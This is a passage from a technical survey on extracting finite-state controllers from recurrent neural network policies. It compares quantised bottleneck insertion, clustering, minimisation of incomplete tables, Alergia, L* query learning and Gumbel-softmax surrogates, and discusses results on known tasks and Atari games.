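A QBN with B units allows 3ᴮ codes, because each unit takes one of three values, but far fewer occur in practice. Carr and colleagues point out that the observation sequences may not reach every hidden state. Similar hidden states also tend to get the same code, so a network whose hidden state keeps returning to a few regions produces few codes.

The amount of data also limits the number of codes. Each step adds at most one new code, so an episode of 2,000 steps cannot produce many more than 2,000 codes, however complicated the network is. In a deterministic game, a policy that always takes its most probable action repeats the same episode, so further runs add no new codes.

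The number of codes also depends on B, though much less than the formula 3ᴮ suggests. Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2020), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, applied the method to Acrobot, in which the agent must swing up a two-link arm. They found 12 memory codes with 4 units and 42 with 8. The documentation for Koul and colleagues' software lists 769 for the same task with 64 units. A count of a few hundred codes therefore depends partly on how coarse the code is and how long the runs are, as well as on the network's memory.

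### Clustering and repeated extraction

The older alternative is to cluster the recorded hidden states directly. An algorithm such as k-means places k centres among them and assigns each hidden state to the nearest centre. Each cluster becomes a memory node, and the recorded steps provide the transitions between nodes. This method is simple and leaves the network unchanged, but the analyst has to choose k or an equivalent setting.

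Clustering can also produce contradictory transitions, because two hidden states in the same cluster can move to different clusters after the same observation. This can happen with the single unit that holds the corridor cue by the update h ← tanh(2h). If one cluster contains both 0.05 and −0.05, ten corridor cells later the first is close to 0.957 and the second is close to −0.957. The analyst can use the more common transition, allow random transitions or split the cluster. Kolen's example of a network that spreads its hidden states apart shows that splitting may only postpone the problem.

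Quantised bottleneck insertion never produces such contradictions, since the next code depends only on the current code and the observation code. However, it can still merge states that the policy needs to distinguish. If 0.05 and −0.05 share a code that decodes to 0, the modified unit stays at 0 and forgets the cue. The error now appears as a change in the policy's behaviour, which is more practical because one can measure it by running the modified policy and try to repair it by fine-tuning. Koul and colleagues make a similar argument against the older methods, whose machines are separate from the network and only approximate it.

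A method that uses only a network's behaviour and hidden states can be applied more widely. *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, by Jacobsson, Frank and Federici, uses CrySSMEx, which extracts finite-state descriptions without using the network's layout or weights. Their variant produces Moore machines, and they tested it on a network trained to predict language.

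The methods so far extract a machine once, from a finished network. Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, extract one repeatedly during training. They study problems where the transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain intervals, and they want a controller that does well even in the worst case. Each round has four steps:

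1. A planner computes a policy for one set of probabilities within the intervals.
2. A recurrent network learns to imitate the planner's action probabilities.
3. An extraction step turns the network into a finite-state controller.
4. An exact calculation finds the controller's worst-case cost and a set of probabilities that produces it, which the next round uses.

Galesloot and colleagues keep the best controller found so far. Gradient training does not guarantee that each round improves on the last. Their method has an advantage over optimising a controller directly because they don't have to fix the number of nodes and their connections in advance. In their experiments, a competing method that does fix them sometimes produced worse results when given more memory.

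### Minimising a table with blanks

A complete transition table is straightforward to minimise. Two states of a Moore machine can merge if they have the same action and every observation takes them to states that can also merge. The algorithm groups states by action, then repeatedly splits any group whose members move to different groups after the same observation, until no group needs splitting. Merging each group into one state gives the unique smallest machine with the same behaviour on every input sequence.

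Extracted tables are rarely complete. One of Koul and colleagues' Pong tables has 380 memory codes and 374 observation codes, or 142,120 cells. A 2,000-step episode could fill at most 1.4% of them.

For minimisation, Koul and colleagues cite Paull and Unger (1959), who developed a method for circuit tables in which some entries are unspecified. A blank in such a table can mean that an input cannot occur. For example, *Minimum-State Sequential Circuits for a Restricted Class of Incompletely Specified Flow Tables* (1962) deals with relay circuits in which every blank comes from a limit on how the inputs can change. The designer can safely fill these blanks with whatever makes the circuit smallest. In a table extracted from a policy, a blank only means that the combination of state and observation did not occur in the recorded runs, and the policy would still do something definite if it did.

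When blanks can be filled freely, two states can be merged if they are compatible. They are compatible if they have the same action and, for every observation with an entry in both rows, their next states are also compatible.

Compatibility is harder to work with than equivalence. According to the University of Washington lecture slides *22 Minimization*, equivalence of states is transitive only when a machine is fully specified. IIT Kharagpur's *FSM minimisation* gives a six-state example in which state C has no specified output for one input. C is therefore compatible with state A, which outputs 0 for that input, and with state D, which outputs 1, but A and D are not compatible with each other. C can merge with only one of them, and the choice can affect which other states can merge.

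As a result, there can be several smallest machines, and finding one may require a long search. Paull and Unger reported applying their procedures to about two dozen tables with up to about 15 rows, none of which took more than two hours. The 1962 paper on relay circuits calls the general procedures impractical for computers because they require so much enumeration. Computers are much faster now, but the problem is NP-complete, and extracted tables can have thousands of rows. A machine described as minimal may therefore not be the smallest possible.

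### A four-state example

Suppose a policy runs for one short episode, in which it takes the actions a, b, a and b. It observes x after the first action, y after the second and z after the third. Its hidden state has a different code each time, so the extracted machine has four states:

| State | Action | After x | After y | After z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 2 | blank | blank |
| 2 | b | blank | 3 | blank |
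| 3 | a | blank | blank | 4 |
| 4 | b | blank | blank | blank |

States 1 and 3 have the same action, and no observation has an entry in both rows, so they are compatible. The same is true of states 2 and 4. Merging each pair gives a machine with two states, A for action a and B for action b. In the recorded transitions, x and z now lead from A to B, and y leads from B to A.

Three of the six cells in the smaller table are still blank. One way to fill them is to let each observation lead to the same state from everywhere:

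| State | Action | After x | After y | After z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | a | B | A | B |
| B | b | B | A | B |

This machine appears to use no memory, because the latest observation alone determines its action. But filling the blanks so that every observation leads from A to B and from B to A also reproduces the episode perfectly. The resulting machine is an open-loop policy, which ignores its observations and alternates between the two actions.

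The original policy might work in either of these ways or in neither. For instance, it might count its steps and take a third action at step five. The episode is consistent with all of these possibilities, and minimisation adds no information about which is correct.

The formal definitions in the Archive of Formal Proofs' *Theory Minimisation* use a different rule, under which a blank matches only another blank. No two of the four states can then merge, because each has entries for a different set of observations. The same episode therefore yields a minimal machine with four states instead of two.

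### When the minimum is one state per action

The collapse in this example follows from a general result. Suppose every observation symbol occurs on only one transition in the table, and the states have k different actions between them. If blanks can be filled freely, the smallest Moore machine that reproduces the recorded behaviour has exactly k states. These states can also be connected so that the next state depends only on the observation.

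A Moore machine has one action per state, so it needs at least k states to produce k actions. Merging all states that have the same action shows that k are enough. Each observation has only one entry in the whole table, so merging cannot create conflicting transitions. If that entry leads to a state with action a, the rest of the observation's column can be filled with the merged state for a. This gives a complete machine with k states that agrees with every recorded transition.

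The proof does not depend on how the network uses its memory. The minimised machine would have the same k states whether the original policy tracked a detailed belief, counted steps or ignored its memory.

One state per action is enough exactly when, in the recorded data, the previous action and the new observation symbol together always determine the next action. If the smallest possible machine has more states than there are actions, it must store more than its last action. This may still reveal little about the original network, because the observation QBN may give two different images the same symbol. The machine may then need memory to distinguish situations that the network could distinguish from the images alone.

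### How the published machines treat blanks

Koul and colleagues do not state how their minimisation treats blanks, apart from citing Paull and Unger. Later counts by Danesh and colleagues, who used the same approach, show that it merges states that have been seen with different observations. They counted decision points, which are states whose next state depends on the observation. One of their Boxing machines had 1,274 states and no decision points before minimisation. Minimisation reduced it to 19 states, all of them decision points.

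The new decision points must come from merging states whose rows have entries in different columns. If a blank matched only another blank, two states could merge only if they had entries for the same observations and those entries led to states that also merged. Merging states that each have a single next state would then give a state with a single next state, so no new decision points would appear.

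The three-state Pong machine of Koul and colleagues also appears to contain blanks after minimisation. They report that each observation leads to the same state regardless of the current state, and that they merge observations with identical transitions. If the transition table were complete, merging would leave at most three observation symbols, one for each state an observation could lead to. The smallest Pong machine has ten, so at least seven of its columns must have blanks, and "regardless of the current state" can apply only to the states in which each symbol was recorded.

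This undermines the conclusion that the Pong policy does not use its memory. The policy's table before minimisation had almost as many observation symbols as states, so most symbols probably occurred on very few transitions. When symbols do not repeat, the general result predicts that a policy with three actions, as in Pong, will reduce to three states that seem to react only to the latest observation. The policy may be memoryless, but one that relied on memory could produce the same machine. Resetting the network's hidden state at every step and checking whether its actions change would be a more informative test.

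Danesh and colleagues' own results point to the opposite interpretation. At one setting, their Pong machine had no decision points before minimisation, as expected of an open-loop policy. In a deterministic game, a single repeated episode is compatible with both interpretations, as in the four-state example.

The number of observation symbols can greatly affect the size of the minimised machine, as the results for Bowling show. In Koul and colleagues' experiments, the QBN gave every Bowling image the same symbol, so the table had only one column and almost no blanks. The smallest machines had 24 or 33 states. Danesh and colleagues' QBNs produced more than 500 symbols for the same game, and their minimised machines had only four or five states. Both groups' machines scored 60. The underlying networks may have differed, but a table with more columns also has more blanks, which makes states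 easier to merge, so a finer description of the observations can make the memory look smaller.

These problems matter less when there are few observation symbols and the runs are long enough to fill most of the table. Koul and colleagues tested their method on artificial tasks of this kind, with known solutions and at most eight observation symbols before minimisation. In most cases it recovered the correct machine.

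### What happens when the machine reaches a blank

In a deterministic game, a minimised machine that agrees with every recorded transition replays the recorded episode. It never reaches a cell that was blank, so the way the blanks are filled doesn't affect its score. The machine is equivalent on reachable histories, but only because the environment and the policy together produce a single history.

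Tasks with random starting positions or random events test the filled cells. The following scores come from Danesh and colleagues and from the documentation of Koul and colleagues' code:

| Task | Source | Score before minimisation | Score after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | both | 500 | 500 |
| Acrobot | documentation | −73.95 | −89.4 |
| Acrobot, 8 memory units | Danesh and colleagues | −77.1 | −86 |
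| Lunar Lander | documentation | 198 | 115 |
| Lunar Lander, 64 observation units | Danesh and colleagues | 204.9 | 147 |

Minimising a complete table cannot change a machine's behaviour, so blank entries that were filled in badly are a likely cause of these losses. Some of the difference may also be chance, because scores in these tasks vary between episodes. The Cart Pole score did not drop, which suggests that the minimised machine handled new situations well in that task.

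The documentation also lists the Atari game Chopper Command, where the score fell from 4,000 to 1,890. If this was the deterministic version, as in the published Atari experiments, the machine should have replayed the recorded game, so badly filled blanks cannot explain the drop. In that case, either the test differed from the recorded runs or the minimisation did not preserve all the recorded transitions.

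Danesh and colleagues object to minimisation for a different reason. It can merge situations that a human observer would see as unrelated, which makes the machine harder to understand. One state of their minimised Ms. Pac-Man machine combines images from the start of the game, when many rewards are left, with images from the end, when few are. They therefore analyse the larger machine and simplify only its diagram, for example by drawing a long sequence without decision points as a single arrow.

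Another option is to fill in the blank cells using the formula for c′, which gives a next code for every combination of memory code and observation code, including those that never occurred. Each new code that appears gets its own row, and the process continues until the table is complete. Ordinary minimisation then gives the smallest machine that behaves like the discretised network on all inputs. The table may become very large, since the only general limit is 3ᴮ rows, and many of the new entries will describe how the network responds to situations it never encountered in training.

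Carr and colleagues similarly obtain the action probabilities by querying the network's final layer for each pair of memory node and observation, but they take the memory updates from simulated runs. They warn that adding memory nodes can lead to a controller based on extrapolated information.

With a model of the environment, one can find out which missing transitions matter. The controllers of Galesloot and colleagues specify a next node for every pair of node and observation, so their exact evaluation covers every situation that can arise in the model, including those absent from the data. If a guessed transition leads to bad decisions, the controller's computed cost includes their effect.

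## Learning a controller from the policy's behaviour

One can also look for a policy's memory nodes without reading its hidden state, because whether two histories share a node depends only on how the policy acts after them. Methods that compare behaviour work with any network design, but they need enough data to judge whether the policy acts the same way after both histories.

Hudák and colleagues use two methods to learn a controller from the policy's behaviour. Alergia merges recorded histories that have statistically similar continuations. Their own method trains a second neural network, whose memory is discrete by design, to imitate the original network. In query learning, an older approach, the algorithm chooses which histories to feed to the network.

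### Merging histories with Alergia

Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published Alergia in 1994. *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) adapted it to systems with inputs and outputs, which for a policy are observations and actions, respectively.

Suppose a network runs 40 times in the corridor task, 20 times with each cue. Half of the corridors have one cell and half have two. The network draws its actions at random from its action probabilities, so it sometimes turns the wrong way. Alergia first arranges the episodes in a prefix tree, where episodes share a path for as long as their observations and actions agree. The table shows the actions at each node of the tree, leaving out the ends of episodes:

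| History so far | At a cue | In a corridor cell | At the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 forward | no data | no data |
| "Left" | no data | 20 forward | no data |
| "Left", 1 cell | no data | 10 forward | 9 left, 1 right |
| "Left", 2 cells | no data | no data | 8 left, 2 right |
| "Right" | no data | 20 forward | no data |
| "Right", 1 cell | no data | 10 forward | 1 left, 9 right |
| "Right", 2 cells | no data | no data | 2 left, 8 right |

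Alergia then works outwards from the start and compares each node with those it has already kept. Two nodes are compatible if they meet two conditions: first, their action frequencies do not differ significantly for any observation that occurs at both, and second, the nodes that follow them after the same observation and action are also compatible. The "left" and "right" nodes meet the first condition because the network always walks forward in a corridor cell. They should fail the second because, one cell later, the network turns left in 9 of 10 cases after "left" and in 1 of 10 after "right".

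When two nodes are compatible, Alergia redirects the arrow leading to one so that it points to the other, adds their counts, and merges their successors in the same way. A node compatible with none of those already kept becomes a new memory node. In this example, the result should be the familiar two-node controller. Its probabilities are the combined frequencies, so it copies the network's mistakes as well as its memory. In node L, for example, it turns left at the junction with probability 17/20, or 0.85.

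### Hoeffding bounds and chi-squared tests

The outcome depends on which differences count as significant. Mao and colleagues use a test based on Hoeffding's inequality. If the policy chose an action f₁ times out of n₁ at one node and f₂ times out of n₂ at the other, the nodes pass when

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂) · √(½ ln(2/ε)).

A smaller ε makes the test more lenient and the controller smaller. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) gives 0.05 as the default in AALpy, the software library that Hudák and colleagues use.

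With ten cases at each node, the right-hand side is 0.86. The frequencies of left turns after the two cues, 0.9 and 0.1, differ by only 0.8, so the test allows "left" and "right" to merge, and the controller no longer records which cue appeared.

Hudák and colleagues replace this test with a chi-squared test of homogeneity, which compares the actual counts with those expected if both nodes had the same probabilities. The expected counts are five left turns and five right turns at each node. Each actual count differs from its expected count by four, so the test statistic is 4 × 4²/5 = 12.8. This is far above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the nodes stay separate. The same test merges the nodes for one and two cells after "left", where the statistic is 0.39.

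Hoeffding's inequality holds for any probabilities and any number of cases, so the test based on it is cautious. The chi-squared test is an approximation that needs reasonably large counts, but it detects smaller differences. The Hoeffding test needs 738 cases at each node to tell a frequency of 0.6 from one of 0.5, while the chi-squared test needs 191. Hudák and colleagues report that switching to the chi-squared test distinguishes memory nodes better but produces slightly larger controllers that take longer to verify.

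When data are scarce, Alergia tends to merge too much and can easily lose rare but important behaviour, because it merges nodes unless the data show that they differ. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* gives an example using only 200 short recordings of a faulty car alarm. The best of several variants made one mistake, merging a faulty armed state with the corresponding working one.

### When Alergia finds the right controller

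If a finite-state controller underlies the recurrent policy, Alergia converges to a controller with the same structure given unlimited data. Hudák and colleagues state this condition explicitly. It is a strong condition that excludes networks that count without limit. The guarantee also does not bound Alergia's error when a small controller only approximates the network.

The underlying controller must also be deterministic, meaning that the node, observation and action together determine the next node. Mao and colleagues tested the effect of this requirement on simulated slot machines. For a deterministic machine with 437 states, Alergia found 436 states from 160,000 recorded symbols and all 437 from 640,000. They then made the machine nondeterministic by adding a second "bar" symbol that looked the same as the first but changed the odds on the other reels. In one situation, the best achievable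 chance of getting three bars on the next spin was 0.30, but it was 0.07 in the learned model. *Active Learning of Markov Decision Processes using Baum-Welch algorithm (Extended)* (2021) notes that the deterministic approximation of a nondeterministic system often has more states than the system itself.

Mao and colleagues also assume that every input keeps occurring in every state. This may not hold for a policy, because its inputs are observations and the environment determines which ones can come next. In the corridor example, the start shares no observations with "left" or with "right", so there is no evidence against merging it with either. Mao and colleagues always compare the original counts from the tree, even after a merge, so their procedure would merge "left" into the start, then "right", and produce a single node that turns left half of the time. More episodes would not help,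 because no episode begins with a corridor cell.

Some versions of Alergia avoid this by comparing combined counts. After "left" is merged into the start, the combined counts include data on corridor cells, so the comparison with "right" fails, as it should. Convergence is harder to prove for these versions, since counts combined because they passed a test are no longer independent samples. Mao and colleagues instead record an error whenever the system rejects an input, which keeps states that accept different inputs separate. Doing the same for impossible observations would preserve the information from the cue but add nodes that the policy does not need.

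### Query learning

Recorded episodes leave many combinations of node and observation untested, but one can test them directly if the network is available. Dana Angluin's L* algorithm (1987) learns a finite automaton this way, using two types of query. A membership query takes one input sequence and returns the correct output. An equivalence query takes a proposed automaton and returns either confirmation or a counterexample, a sequence that the automaton gets wrong.

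L* keeps a table with histories as rows and possible continuations as columns. Each cell holds the output for the history followed by the continuation. Histories with identical rows represent the same state. When extending a known history by one input produces a row that matches no existing row, L* adds a state and fills in more cells. Once every extension matches an existing row, L* proposes an automaton. L* adds part of any counterexample it receives as a new column, which splits at least one state.

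In the corridor task, a version of L* for Mealy machines can start with the four single observations as columns. Suppose the network turns left at a junction when it has seen no cue. The empty history and "left" then have identical rows, while "right" has a different row because the network turns right at the junction after that cue. The table is complete after 36 membership queries, and L* builds the two-node controller from it as its hypothesis.

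Membership queries are easy to answer by running the network, but equivalence queries would require checking infinitely many histories. *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) proves that no algorithm can answer equivalence queries in general for recurrent language models with rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) shows that such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. No algorithm can compute a distance between the network and an automaton either, because a distance of zero would mean they are equivalent. On real hardware, a check is possible in principle, but there are far too many hidden states to go through.

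Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, approximate the equivalence query by searching for disagreements. They do use the hidden state for this. Their program divides the hidden states into regions, starting with just one, and treats the regions as the states of a rough second automaton. It then follows the same input sequences through both automata and looks for two kinds of conflict:

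- The network and the L* automaton give different outputs for a sequence. The sequence is a counterexample.
- Two sequences lead to the same region but to different states of the L* automaton. Some continuation distinguishes those two states, so the program adds it to both sequences and runs the network. If the network disagrees with the L* automaton, this yields a counterexample. Otherwise the region contains hidden states that behave differently, and the program splits it.

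The search stops when the two automata agree or time runs out. Agreement does not prove that either matches the network, since both could be wrong in the same way.

Even so, query learning gives a lower bound on the size of any exact finite-state copy of the network. L* separates two states only if the network's outputs differ after some continuation, so an exact copy needs at least as many states as L* has found. Discretisation gives no such bound, because it can separate hidden vectors that lead to the same behaviour.

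The targeted search also finds errors that random testing misses. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training examples and 2,000 test examples correctly. Within seconds, their program found that the network accepted "25.net", whereas random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. But L* then had to account for all such errors, and the last automaton it completed had 134 states and agreed with the network on the training examples little better than chance.

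Recurrent policies are likely to cause the same difficulty. L* combines observations freely, so many of its queries are histories the environment never produces, such as a junction followed by another junction. It may add nodes to reproduce the network's behaviour on those histories.

Standard L* also requires exact, repeatable outputs, but a policy's action probabilities can differ slightly after almost every history. *Learning deterministic weighted automata with queries and counterexamples* adapts L* to probabilities by treating two values as equal if they differ by less than a set tolerance. This makes small automata possible again, but the number of states depends on the tolerance.

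### A surrogate network with a chosen number of nodes

Hudák and colleagues' other method fixes the maximum number of nodes in advance. It trains a surrogate, a second network that imitates the policy, which they call a self-interpretable Gumbel-softmax network. The surrogate's memory is a vector m with one entry per node. In the finished controller, m is one-hot, meaning that the entry for the current node is 1 and the rest are 0.

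At each step, the surrogate computes action probabilities and a score pᵢ for each possible next node. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The finished controller samples its next node from these probabilities, but sampling blocks the gradient during training, as rounding does.

The solution starts from a different way to make the same draw. Add an independent random number gᵢ to each score, drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution, and pick the node with the highest total. This selects each node with exactly its softmax probability. During training, the surrogate replaces the choice of the highest total with a smooth approximation:

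m = Softmax((p + g)/τ).

Lowering the temperature τ brings m closer to one-hot. Suppose the three next nodes have probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the random numbers are 0.1, 1.0 and −0.3. At τ = 1, m is (0.56, 0.39, 0.05), a mixture of nodes. At τ = 0.1, it is (0.97, 0.03, 0.00), which almost selects the first node alone. Training gradually lowers the temperature, so the surrogate starts with smooth gradients and ends with almost discrete memory.

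The surrogate learns from recorded observations and actions by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the policy's action. The loss is 0.105 when q is 0.9 and 0.693 when q is 0.5. Minimising cross-entropy is maximum likelihood estimation, so it has the weakness described earlier for rare but important decisions. In the 598-cell corridor, a surrogate that does not retain the cue fails half of the time, but this adds a loss of only 0.693 once in 600 steps, or about 0.001 per step.

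After training, Hudák and colleagues read off the controller by going through every pair of node and observation:

1. Set m to the one-hot vector for the node.
2. Run the surrogate on m and the observation.
3. Enter its action probabilities in the controller's action table.
4. Enter its probabilities for the next node in the memory table.

Finally, they remove any nodes that the controller cannot reach from its starting point. The tables have no blanks, but the surrogate extrapolated the entries for combinations that never occurred.

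Hudák and colleagues designed this method to correct several faults of quantised bottleneck networks. One is that three-valued units allow a maximum of 9 or 27 nodes but not 10. In this method, a surrogate with ten memory entries has at most ten nodes. Another fault is that a quantised network always moves to a single next code, so it cannot update its memory at random. Random updates can make better use of a few nodes, as in the three-node sign counter that left its limits only one time in five.

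The last fault is that the straight-through estimator's gradient is biased. Gumbel-softmax has a true gradient, but it is the gradient of the smooth surrogate, not of the discrete controller. A mixture of nodes such as (0.56, 0.39, 0.05) can also carry more information than a single node, so if the surrogate still relies on such mixtures at the end of training, the discrete controller will perform worse than the surrogate.

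Two design choices push the surrogate to use little memory. It has more and larger layers than the original policy, so it can work out as much as possible from the current observation. Its recurrent layer uses dropout at a rate of 0.2, which makes memory less reliable by randomly switching off a fifth of the values during training. A controller from this method may therefore be small partly because the method is designed to favour reacting to the current observation. That is reasonable when the aim is a good small controller, but it makes the number of nodes weaker evidence about what the original network stores.

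Hudák and colleagues also tried training the discrete network directly by reinforcement learning. It explored poorly and learned much more slowly than an ordinary recurrent network. This result supports training the recurrent policy first and extracting a controller from it afterwards.

### Large observation sets

Methods that count or query individual observations work poorly when there are many observations. On evade-n17, which has 158,000 observations, Hudák and colleagues recorded an average of only six or seven steps per observation. The Hoeffding test with ε = 0.05 cannot separate two nodes with fewer than eight cases each, even if the policy always turns left at one and always right at the other. The basic form of L* described above would need about 75 billion membership queries to fill its table for a three-node controller.

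Alergia's tree also branches on actions, which leaves even less data at each node. The networks of Hudák and colleagues update their hidden state from observations alone, so the policy's random choices of action do not affect its memory. But the tree gives each sequence of actions its own path. If the policy chooses between two actions at random for ten steps, a single sequence of observations can lead to 1,024 different nodes.

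One remedy is to group observations before learning. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025) do this for networks with real-valued inputs in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They divide the possible inputs into finitely many classes and build a prefix tree with one branch per class, labelling each branch with the interval of values that occurred. They then merge nodes that have the same output and similar hidden states, so the method requires access to the network's hidden states.

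On seven test languages, the extracted automata had between one and four states and matched the networks perfectly. These languages depend almost entirely on whether each number is negative, so it was obvious how to divide the numbers into classes. If the classes are too coarse, two inputs that produce the same sequence of classes can require different outputs. The program can detect this in the recorded data, and the user can then try finer classes.

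In *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026) learn the groups from robot demonstrations. Their program turns each camera image and joint position into a feature vector and clusters these vectors into symbols. It then runs a modified L*. It has no network to query, so it answers each membership query by finding recorded moments with a similar history and looking up what the robot did next. It tests a proposed machine by checking whether some path through the machine reproduces the actions in each test trajectory, within a tolerance. Any trajectory that no path reproduces is used as a counterexample.

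The resulting machine supplies a rough action, and another network corrects it using the current image. The machine's current node is the controller's only memory, so this is a finite-memory policy even though its observations are continuous. On a robotic peg-insertion task, the controller succeeded 85.6% of the time, compared with 86.7% for the expert policy. But the correcting network means the controller is no longer a finite table, so its value cannot be computed from a table of nodes and observations.

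Hudák and colleagues' surrogate needs no separate step to group observations, because a neural network can treat similar observations alike. They must still list every observation to extract the controller, which rules out raw images.

### Choosing a method

The methods differ most in how they determine the number of nodes and in what they guarantee:

| | Alergia | L* with approximate equivalence checks | Gumbel-softmax surrogate |
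|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | depends on the data and the test | grows with each counterexample | at most the chosen limit |
| Random memory updates | only through the random choice of action | no | yes |
| Many observations | needs repeated histories | needs very many queries | can generalise across similar observations |
| Guarantee | converges if a suitable finite controller exists and the data cover it | never has more states than an exact copy needs | none |

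Control over size matters in practice: in the worst case, Hudák and colleagues found that verification took six times as long with Alergia.

When the target is a small finite machine with few inputs, automata learning can be much more efficient than gradient descent. *Warm Starting State-Space Models with Automata Learning* (Fishell, Kouteili and Santolucito, 2026) compared the two on finite-state systems from a benchmark collection. The gradient-trained models, which were recurrent networks with linear updates, needed orders of magnitude more data and did not learn the state structure. These models had no discrete memory layer, so the surrogate might do better.

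On the larger problems of Hudák and colleagues, the surrogate's controllers achieved significantly higher values than Alergia's on four of the seven problems with a single known model, and the two methods did not differ significantly on the other three. One of those three was evade-n17, which has by far the most observations, so a large observation set does not always put Alergia at a disadvantage.

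## Extraction experiments on known machines and on Atari policies

An extraction method is easiest to judge on a task whose smallest correct machine is already known. Koul and colleagues therefore tested quantised bottleneck insertion on two groups of small tasks before applying it to Atari games, where the smallest correct machine is unknown. On the small tasks, the method recovered the correct machine in 22 of 26 trials. The machines extracted from the Atari policies are also small, but their size is hard to interpret because those games play out identically every time.

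### A task with adjustable memory

In the first group of tasks, called Mode Counter, the environment is always in one of four modes, and the agent has to choose the matching action at every step. The agent never sees the mode. It receives a number between 0 and 1, which on some steps reveals the mode (up to 0.25 for mode 1, from 0.25 to 0.5 for mode 2, and so on) and on other steps is pure noise. Each mode lasts for a fixed number of steps before the next one begins. There are three versions:

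- Amnesia: every mode lasts one step and every observation is informative, so the agent needs no memory.
- Blind: the modes follow a fixed order and no observation is informative, so the agent has to count steps.
- Tracker: the next mode is random, modes can last several steps, and only the first observation in each mode is informative.

Tracker is the hardest. Suppose mode 2 lasts three steps and the agent observes 0.4, 0.9 and 0.1. The agent should choose action 2 all three times, ignoring the last two numbers, and then use the next observation to identify the new mode. It therefore needs a node for each combination of mode and elapsed time, and this version has ten such combinations.

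Koul and colleagues trained a GRU with eight hidden units on each version by having it imitate the optimal policy. They then tried QBNs with four or eight units for the observations and for the memory, which gives four settings per task:

| Task | States in the correct machine | States before minimisation | States after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4 | 6–7 | 4 in all settings |
| Blind | 10 | 12–15 | 10 in all settings |
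| Tracker | 10 | 23–91 | 10 in three settings, 50 in one |

(For one Blind setting, the published table lists 5 states before minimisation and 10 after, which is impossible. The software documentation reproduced by Ecosyste.ms gives 15 instead of 5.)

The extracted machines also used memory as each task required. The Blind machine had a single observation symbol, so its transitions could not depend on what the agent saw. In the Amnesia machine, the current observation symbol alone determined the next state.

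The Tracker failure occurred with the smallest QBNs, which had four units each. The discretised policy scored 0.98 out of 1, and fine-tuning did not improve it. Inserting either QBN alone gave a perfect score, so Koul and colleagues attribute the failure to the two QBNs' combined errors. After minimisation, this slightly faulty policy needed 50 states, five times as many as the correct one.

### The Tomita grammars

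The second group consists of the Tomita grammars, seven sets of binary strings that researchers often use to test methods for learning finite-state machines. Grammar 5, for example, contains the strings with an even number of zeros and an even number of ones. Grammar 6 contains those in which the number of ones minus the number of zeros is a multiple of three. Koul and colleagues turned each grammar into a control task with two actions, "accept" and "reject", and a reward for choosing correctly at the end of the string. They trained GRUs with ten hidden units on strings of up to 50 symbols, again by imitation. Because the only observations are 0 and 1, they needed a QBN only for the GRU's memory.

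| Grammar | States in the correct machine | 8-unit QBN: before → after minimisation | 16-unit QBN: before → after minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 13 → 2 | 28 → 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 → 3 | 14 → 3 |
| 3 | 5 | 34 → 5 | 39 → 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 17 → 4 | 18 → 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 192 → 115 | 316 → 4 |
| 6 | 3 | 100 → 12 | 518 → 11 |
| 7 | 5 | 25 → 5 | 107 → 5 |

Koul and colleagues mention only grammar 6 as an exception in their text, but the smaller QBN also failed on grammar 5. Its policy classified 96% of the test strings correctly, and the minimised machine had 115 states instead of four. The larger QBN produced more states before minimisation, but they merged into the correct four because its policy made no errors on the test strings. On grammar 6 the original network was only 99% accurate, so even a perfect copy would have had more than three states.

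Across both groups of tasks, every policy with a perfect test score gave the correct machine, and all four policies with imperfect scores gave machines that were too large. A large minimal machine can therefore result from small errors in the policy rather than from a task that needs a lot of memory.

Extracting a correct machine also does not show that the network is correct on every input. The four-state machine for grammar 5 works on strings of any length, but Koul and colleagues tested the network on only 100 strings, from the same range of lengths as its training data. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) tests generalisation to longer inputs. Some of its recurrent controllers, trained on inputs of at most five symbols, were still exactly right on inputs of 500 symbols, the longest tested. Its formal proofs apply to the discrete controllers extracted from these networks, and extend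 to the networks themselves only under further conditions.

All the networks in these tests learned by imitating a known solution, so the results provide little evidence about whether reinforcement learning produces discrete memory. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) studies that question by hiding a known automaton in a reinforcement learning task with rare rewards. The agent never receives the automaton, which serves only to measure whether the network has learned to track the automaton's state.

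### Six Atari games

For the Atari experiments, Koul and colleagues trained GRUs with 32 hidden units by reinforcement learning. At each step, the network received one greyscale image of 80 by 80 pixels. They used deterministic versions of the games, in which the same actions always lead to the same result. For each game, they tried four combinations of QBN sizes.

| Game | Network's score | Score after discretising and fine-tuning | States before minimisation | States after minimisation | Observation symbols after minimisation |
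|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Minimisation did not change any of these scores. In the first four games, the discretised policy matched the network's score or came within 3% of it. It lost about half of the score in Breakout and between 21% and 43% in Space Invaders.

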